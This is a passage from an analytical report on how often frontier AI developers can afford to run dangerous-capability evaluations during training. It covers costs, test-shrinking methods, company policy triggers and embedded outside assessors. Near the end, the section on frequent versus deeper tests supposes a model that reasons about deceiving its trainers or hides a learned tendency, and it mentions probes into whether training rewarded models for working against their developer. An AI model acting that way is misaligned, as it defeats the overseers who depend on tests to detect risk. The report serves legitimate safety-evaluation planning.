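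Shi and colleagues intend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and say final scores still need full runs. The method also needs finished attempts at the same benchmark by other agents, so a developer with a new private hacking suite would first have to run the full suite on several older models.

If the filter halves the number of tasks and early stopping cuts the remaining chip time by 26%, a round takes about 37% of its original chip time. Over 1,000 checkpoints, Suite B would fall from 11% of pretraining's chip time to about 4%, and Suite C from 220% to about 80%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the filter removes many of the hopeless attempts that early stopping would have cut short. Even with both methods, Suite C takes too much chip time to run at every checkpoint.

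### Why agentic tests are harder to shrink

Benchmarks like MMLU have far more questions than are needed to rank models, so most of the savings from shrinking them come from removing the excess. Agentic benchmarks have little excess. Suite B's 100 tasks are about the minimum needed to detect a 5-point change between similar checkpoints, and removing half of them at random would raise the smallest detectable change to about 7 points.

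An agent's result on one task is also a poor guide to its results on others. Ndzomga found that the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was 0.30 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and only 0.03 on Online Mind2Web. Both figures are low partly because many of the agents had tried each task only once, which left their results more subject to chance. With correlations this low, a few tasks can't stand in for the rest as easily as a few questions can for all of MMLU.

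Tests in which a model trains other models can hardly be shortened, and Hugging Face knows of no general method for compressing them. Its example is The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets for comparing model designs. To test one design, researchers train it on each dataset with five settings, for 12 hours each time, which takes 80 training runs and 960 hours on an H100 GPU. The test measures how good the trained model is, and stopping the training halfway would produce a different model.

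Shorter time limits cut the cost but change what the test measures. A model that does well with two hours of GPU time may not do best with 24. Researchers can sometimes cut the cost instead by training every option once and storing the results in a table to reuse in later tests. Building this table for NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for automated model design, took more than 100 TPU-years of computing time. A table also works only when someone can list all the options in advance, and an agent doing open-ended research may try something that isn't in it.

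### Rankings and thresholds

A safety policy usually sets a threshold for what a model can do. If a developer must strengthen its security once a model succeeds on 20% of hacking tasks, knowing that checkpoint 600 is better than checkpoint 500 doesn't show whether checkpoint 600 has reached 20%. The results for Flash-HELM and the mid-difficulty filter are therefore weak evidence by themselves, since both methods were judged mainly on rankings. tinyBenchmarks and EarlyEval provide more relevant evidence because they also measured errors in the score itself.

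A ranking can still help if it includes a model the developer has already fully tested. If the developer judged an older model safe and a new checkpoint clearly ranks below it on the relevant tasks, the new checkpoint is probably safe too. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it left out the most expensive biology tests for Claude Opus 5. This method stops working when a checkpoint ranks above the most capable fully tested model, which is when the developer most needs to know whether the checkpoint is safe.

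Methods that predict scores have the same weakness. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model being similar to earlier ones. When the new model was stronger than those used for fitting, which is when Zhang and colleagues think prediction is most needed, the predictions got much worse, and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. Their own method beat that average consistently, but the gains were modest.

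*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) supports this with a harder test, fitting the methods to the bottom 50% or 70% of models by score and testing them on the top 30%. In the hardest version, a random sample of questions did better than all but one of the methods, including the one from tinyBenchmarks. The exception was a method like that of Zhang and colleagues, and its results overlapped with the random sample's. When the test models resembled those used for fitting, the random sample did clearly worse than the more elaborate methods.

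These findings may be too pessimistic for checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are about as similar as two models can be. A developer could run the full suite on checkpoint 500, refit the method, and use it to predict the results for the next few checkpoints. The predictions would probably be good while the model improved gradually, but they could fail after a sudden jump, so the developer shouldn't use them to rule one out.

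### A cheap test as a trigger

These objections matter less if the cheap test is used only to trigger a full round, because it may not need to measure the score accurately. A false alarm costs one round, or about $15,500 of GPU time for Suite C, while missing a dangerous ability could be far worse. The developer can therefore accept a noisy cheap test, provided it rarely misses a real change.

Frequent testing makes up for a cheap test's random errors, but not for tasks the test leaves out. Suppose a cheap test has an 80% chance of detecting a new ability at each checkpoint. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the ability at three checkpoints in a row is under 1%, and with a checkpoint every two hours, the third test starts four hours after the first. But if no task in the test requires the new ability, the test will miss it at all 1,000 checkpoints.

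This favours different tasks from those that are best for ranking. The developer could use medium tasks to track gradual progress and add a few of the hardest ones in rotation. If each small round of Suite B included four of its 20 hardest tasks, each of the 20 would come up every five checkpoints, or about every ten hours. At ten attempts per task, the four tasks would cost 4% as much as a full round. Changing tasks normally makes checkpoints harder to compare, but if no earlier model has solved a task, a single success is worth investigating.

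A developer can also make early stopping safer by using only the success predictor. If the predictor is wrong, the developer records a false success, which staff can check by letting the attempt run to its end. On SWE-bench Verified, the success predictor alone saved 11% of the steps at the 95% limit and 33% at the 75% limit, where 12% of the predicted successes were false. But on Toolathlon it saved almost nothing, and on Terminal-Bench at least 16% of the successes it predicted were false. A developer who wants larger savings could also use the failure predictor at most checkpoints and turn it off in full rounds.

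### Forecasts from cheaper tests and smaller models

A trigger gives useful warning only if the score on the cheap test starts to rise no later than the dangerous ability does. Some researchers try to forecast the result of the expensive test directly. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, which predicts a model's scores on some benchmarks from its scores on others. The paper studies the prediction errors across 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between several predictors as one sign that a forecast may be unreliable. Such disagreement could help a developer decide when to run the real test.

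The paper discusses several possible causes of poor predictions, including too few known scores and a lack of similar benchmarks. A private test of weapons knowledge or hacking may well have both problems, because only its owner has scores for it and public benchmarks may not resemble it.

Forecasts based on shorter attempts can be too low. In AISI's hacking tests, the trend was steeper with the higher token limit, so a forecast based on the lower limit would have underestimated the rate of progress measured with the higher one.

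A small model can sometimes help plan tests for a larger one. Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their method to language models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, then used it to estimate how models with 65 billion weights would do with different prompts. They report good results, but the larger models came from the same family as the smaller ones and still had to answer some of the questions.

Relying on small models alone can miss changes that occur only in larger ones. The Pythia models' late improvement on problems with common terms appeared only in the larger models, so a developer who had first trained a 1-billion-weight model as a preview of a larger run would have had no sign of it. Extrapolating from the large models' own early checkpoints could have missed it too.

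## Choosing which tests to run less often

A developer that can afford to run Suite A at every checkpoint but not Suite C has to decide when to run Suite C. The leading AI companies make a similar decision in their safety policies. Their early policies set fixed intervals of compute or time between assessments, while the current ones mostly tie full assessments to releases and staff judgement.

### Rules on timing

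Several early policies measured the interval between tests in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's 2023 policy required them at every fourfold rise and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress.

Anthropic relaxed its rule in October 2024, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the new one. Under this rule, Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. A model qualifies if automated tests in risky subjects show a gain equivalent to using at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements have accumulated. Anthropic counts those improvements in calendar months because it can't measure their effect more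 precisely. The officer in charge of the policy can also order a full assessment. Otherwise, the model needs no further testing.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no compute rule. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research.

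These promises concern published analyses, and Anthropic is free to test more often. But the worked case's whole 83-day run could fit between two risk reports, and a model in training triggers a separate analysis only if staff are already using it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. During such a pause, a rule tied to releases has no effect, so the rule for models in internal use matters more.

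OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the doubling rule and divides tests into "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated, and every model the framework covers goes through them before deployment. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a dangerous level of ability. A group of senior staff then decides whether the model has reached that level or needs a deep dive, which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also test "an appropriate checkpoint during development".

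The framework may not last much longer. OpenAI was already rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, according to IT之家.

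OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how staff track signs of misbehaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning and use them to decide whether to continue or modify the run. This is close to testing every checkpoint, but it measures what the model tends to do and can use attempts the model makes in training anyway. A dangerous capability evaluation needs new attempts, at tasks that may not resemble those used in training.

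Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They define these points themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development.

These rules would require very few full rounds in the worked case. Suppose the last model the developer fully assessed used a fifth of the new model's training compute, and that algorithms haven't changed. The new model then matches the old one in compute at checkpoint 200, has twice as much at 400 and four times as much at 800.

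| Rule | Full rounds due during the run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: every doubling | 2, at checkpoints 400 and 800 |
| Anthropic, 2023: fourfold rise or three months | 1 or 2 |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025: fourfold rise or six months | 1 or 2 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: sixfold rise or three months of fine-tuning progress | 0 or 1 |
| OpenAI, 2025: before deployment, or at a chosen checkpoint | 0 or 1 |
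| Anthropic, 2026: risk reports and separate analyses | Possibly none |

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. According to the change log in its current policy, the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that staff used the extra days to improve their elicitation, which led to better results.

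The same review found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but one would expect a team in a hurry to omit steps like these.

Anthropic's reason was therefore staff time and the quality of the work. For a similar reason, in July 2026 Anthropic allowed up to 30 days between the date a risk report covers and its publication, so that staff no longer have to add very recent changes at short notice.

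Developers also skip tests they consider unnecessary. Anthropic's 2025 rule exempted models that were not notably more capable than one the company had already assessed, and Anthropic used the same reasoning when it left out the human studies for Claude Opus 5. Similarly, OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models it fine-tunes or compresses from one below its "High" threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

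OpenAI gives no reason in its change log for dropping the doubling rule. Elsewhere in the framework, it says it wants more automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training, so it releases them more often. Improving models with less training would also make training compute a poor guide to when a test is due, but OpenAI doesn't make this argument.

Neither company cites the price of compute in explaining these changes, so the policies aren't evidence that frequent testing uses too much compute. They are better evidence that it takes too much staff time, at least when every round is comprehensive.

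### Several snapshots, one highest score

Anthropic's system cards show more testing than its policy requires. The company tested several snapshots of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, but it hasn't published the exact number, so outsiders can't calculate what the testing cost.

Counting the highest score from any snapshot, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6, is cautious but slightly overstates the model's ability. If five snapshots have the same true ability, one will still score higher than the others by chance. For Suite B, with a 50% success rate and the variance split evenly as before, the highest of five scores would be about 1.3 points too high on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.6 points.

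An error in that direction is safer than the opposite one, but it could trigger expensive and unnecessary safeguards. A developer that tests many checkpoints can deal with this by repeating the round on the highest-scoring checkpoint and using the new result. For Suite B, the repeat costs $5,000 at list price.

### A mixed schedule for the worked case

Suppose the developer runs Suite A at all 1,000 checkpoints, Suite B at every tenth and Suite C at every hundredth.

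| | Rounds | Tokens | Share of pretraining compute | Share of chip time at factor 5 | List price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 1,000 | 10 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| Suite B | 100 | 100 billion | 0.2% | 1.1% | $500,000 |
| Suite C | 10 | 200 billion | 0.4% | 2.2% | $1 million |
| Mixed schedule | 1,110 | 310 billion | 0.7% | 3.4% | $1.55 million |
| All suites at every checkpoint | 3,000 | 21 trillion | 47% | 233% | $105 million |

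The mixed schedule costs about a 68th as much as running every suite on every checkpoint. On the developer's own GPUs, it would take about 96,000 GPU-hours, or $240,000. Suite C still accounts for nearly two-thirds of that total, despite making up less than 1% of the rounds, so its frequency affects the total most. Each extra round of Suite C costs as much as 20 rounds of Suite B or 2,000 of Suite A.

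Some costs are missing from the table. Post-training each of 100 checkpoints on 1 billion tokens before running Suites B and C would add 0.7% of pretraining compute, for a total of about 1.4% of compute and 4.1% of chip time. Running Suite C eight times during reinforcement learning would add about 0.4% in compute, 1.8% in chip time and $800,000 at list price. Staff would probably cost more than the GPUs. Cutting the number of rounds from 1,000 to 100 would still leave about 6,000 hours of staff time, or $600,000, for Suite B alone.

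Anthropic's 2023 policy, which specified using 1% of compute for elicitation, is a rough comparison. The attempts in the mixed schedule would fit within 1% of pretraining compute, but adding the schedule's extra training would bring the total above that.

Even spacing is easy to plan but wastes some rounds. If the developer has already assessed a model trained with a fifth of the compute, it has less reason to run Suite C before checkpoint 200. It could hold the ten rounds at checkpoints 280, 360 and so on up to 1,000, which shortens the gap between them from 8.3 days to 6.7 at no extra cost. Suites A and B should still run from the start, because models trained with equal compute can differ in skill. If the developer has added a lot of biology papers to its training data, for example, the new model may overtake the old one in biology before checkpoint 200.

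### What could happen between rounds

The longest wait depends on which suite can detect the new ability.

| First suite to detect it | Longest wait for a test | Smallest change the suite reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| Suite A | 2 hours | 2 points |
| Suite B | 20 hours | 5 points |
| Suite C | 8.3 days | 11 points |

The serious problem is an ability that only Suite C can detect. Suppose a model learns to keep track of a long attack across many machines. It might need tens of millions of tokens to succeed, far more than Suite B allows per attempt, and its answers in Suite A might not change. The developer could train 99 more checkpoints before the next round of Suite C starts, and that round takes between 41 hours and 17 days.

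More frequent rounds would help only if the attempts are fairly quick. Running Suite C 20 times instead of 10 costs another $1 million at list price and cuts the average wait for a round from 4.2 days to 2.1. If an attempt takes 41 hours, the average time from the jump to a result falls from 5.9 days to 3.8. If it takes 17 days, the average falls only from 21 days to 19, which hardly seems worth the money.

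Anthropic's 2023 policy covered the gap between tests with a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the dangerous level even with six times its effective compute. The next test came after at most a fourfold increase, which was within that margin. By that standard, ten evenly spaced rounds of Suite C would be more than enough, since compute only doubles between checkpoints 100 and 200 and rises by 11% between 900 and 1,000.

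However, Anthropic gave up the fixed margin in 2024 because nobody could predict it confidently. It wrote at the time that the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a small increase in compute between tests could produce a large increase in capability.

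The developer can shorten many of the waits by running an expensive suite early when scores rise on a cheaper one. A 2-point rise on Suite A since the last round of Suite B could trigger an immediate round of Suite B. Chance alone would cause this two or three times in the whole training run, at a cost of about $13,000. A 5-point rise on Suite B since the last round of Suite C could then trigger Suite C. Chance would cause a rise that large in only about one training run in four.

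If the true jump is exactly 5 points, chance will put the measured rise below the 5-point limit about half the time. With a true jump of 8 points, the measured rise would exceed the limit in about 95% of rounds. A developer worried about smaller jumps could lower the limit to 3.5 points and repeat Suite B on both checkpoints after each alert. The repeat costs $10,000, a tenth of the cost of a round of Suite C, and takes about four hours if the GPUs are available.

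If progress is gradual, the 5-point rule can replace the fixed schedule at almost no extra cost. A model that climbs from 0 to 50% on Suite B would trigger about ten rounds of Suite C, or perhaps 12 if noise in the scores triggers some early. If the model makes most of its progress in one week, most of the rounds fall in that week. The rule resembles Anthropic's 2025 rule, under which automated tests could trigger a full assessment. The developer also needs to set a maximum interval between rounds, such as two weeks, in case the model gains abilities that Suites A and B can't detect.

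Confirming a dangerous capability after a trigger can take weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that after the first signs that Astra's hacking ability might be "Critical", OpenAI gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations before confirming it on 1 September. This took more than three weeks, enough time for the training run in the worked case to produce over 250 checkpoints. A developer should therefore decide beforehand what to do while it waits, including whether to keep training and under what security.

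One inexpensive precaution is to keep staff from using a checkpoint until it has passed a round of Suite C. Untested checkpoints would then exist only in storage and in the training and testing systems. Someone could still steal one, and a model could still misbehave in its sandbox, but far fewer people and systems would be exposed. This fits METR's minimum request for tests before widespread internal use.

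### Frequent tests or deeper ones

Hillebrandt, who proposed more frequent tests late in training, and the researcher from Apollo Research both want more testing during training. Their best argument is that developers can't predict when an ability will appear, so they can't know which ten checkpoints to test. A developer that tests rarely may also discover a problem only after staff have been using the model for days.

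The case for frequent testing is stronger for tendencies than for abilities, because a model may learn to hide a tendency but seldom loses an ability. If a model reasons openly about deceiving its trainers for only 50 checkpoints, or about four days, testing every hundredth checkpoint has a 50% chance of missing the whole episode, while testing every tenth would produce five tests during it.

Anthropic's experience with the three-month interval is the best evidence for running fewer, more thorough assessments. A weak test has the same flaw at every checkpoint, so running it a thousand times produces more data but still measures the wrong quantity.

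The numbers support this view for gradual progress. In AISI's example, raising the token limit from 2 million to 50 million lifted a model's success rate from 5% to 30%. If a score climbs steadily from zero to 50% over the worked case's 1,000 checkpoints, a gain of 25 points takes 500 checkpoints, or 41 days. Setting the token limit too low could therefore hide as much ability as going 41 days without a test. The example and the worked case are both simplified, but the difference is large enough that I expect it to remain with more accurate numbers.

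Advocates of frequent testing can reply that Anthropic was describing comprehensive assessments, which keep specialists busy for weeks. Automated rounds don't have to take that much of specialists' time, because most of the work on an automated suite is the same for 100 rounds as for 1,000. OpenAI's framework includes both kinds of test, with the automated ones first.

That reply works only while the automated tests can still separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic's short AI research tasks could no longer do this for Opus 4.6, and another 500 rounds of them would have added almost no information. In that situation the money would be better spent on longer tasks and on people who can judge the results.

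Frequent tests and deep tests compete mainly for staff time, because running Suite A at every checkpoint uses so little compute that dropping it would not free enough compute for even one more round of Suite C. If alerts from the frequent tests start taking up the time of the people who design the deep ones, the developer should raise the alert thresholds or run Suite B less often.

Outside testers face the same choice with far fewer people. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The assessments mostly concern the models' behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, so they don't replace dangerous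 capability evaluations.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 4,000 hours of work, which would allow about four hours per checkpoint if they tested 1,000 checkpoints, with no time left to write a report. OpenAI is giving Apollo selected checkpoints, along with training data, records of interventions in training, and conversations with researchers. Apollo wants to know, for instance, whether training rewarded models for working against their developer, and test scores alone would be a poor way to find out, no matter how many checkpoints they came from.

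Critics of the programme also want more depth. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access. She said only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots," and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

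If the developer chooses which checkpoints the outsiders test, it could leave out the most worrying ones, even by accident. Letting the outsiders draw ten at random would fix this with little extra work. If an ability is present from checkpoint 600 onwards, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will have it. For a tendency that lasts only 50 checkpoints, the chance is 40%, and raising it to 95% would require drawing about 59 checkpoints.
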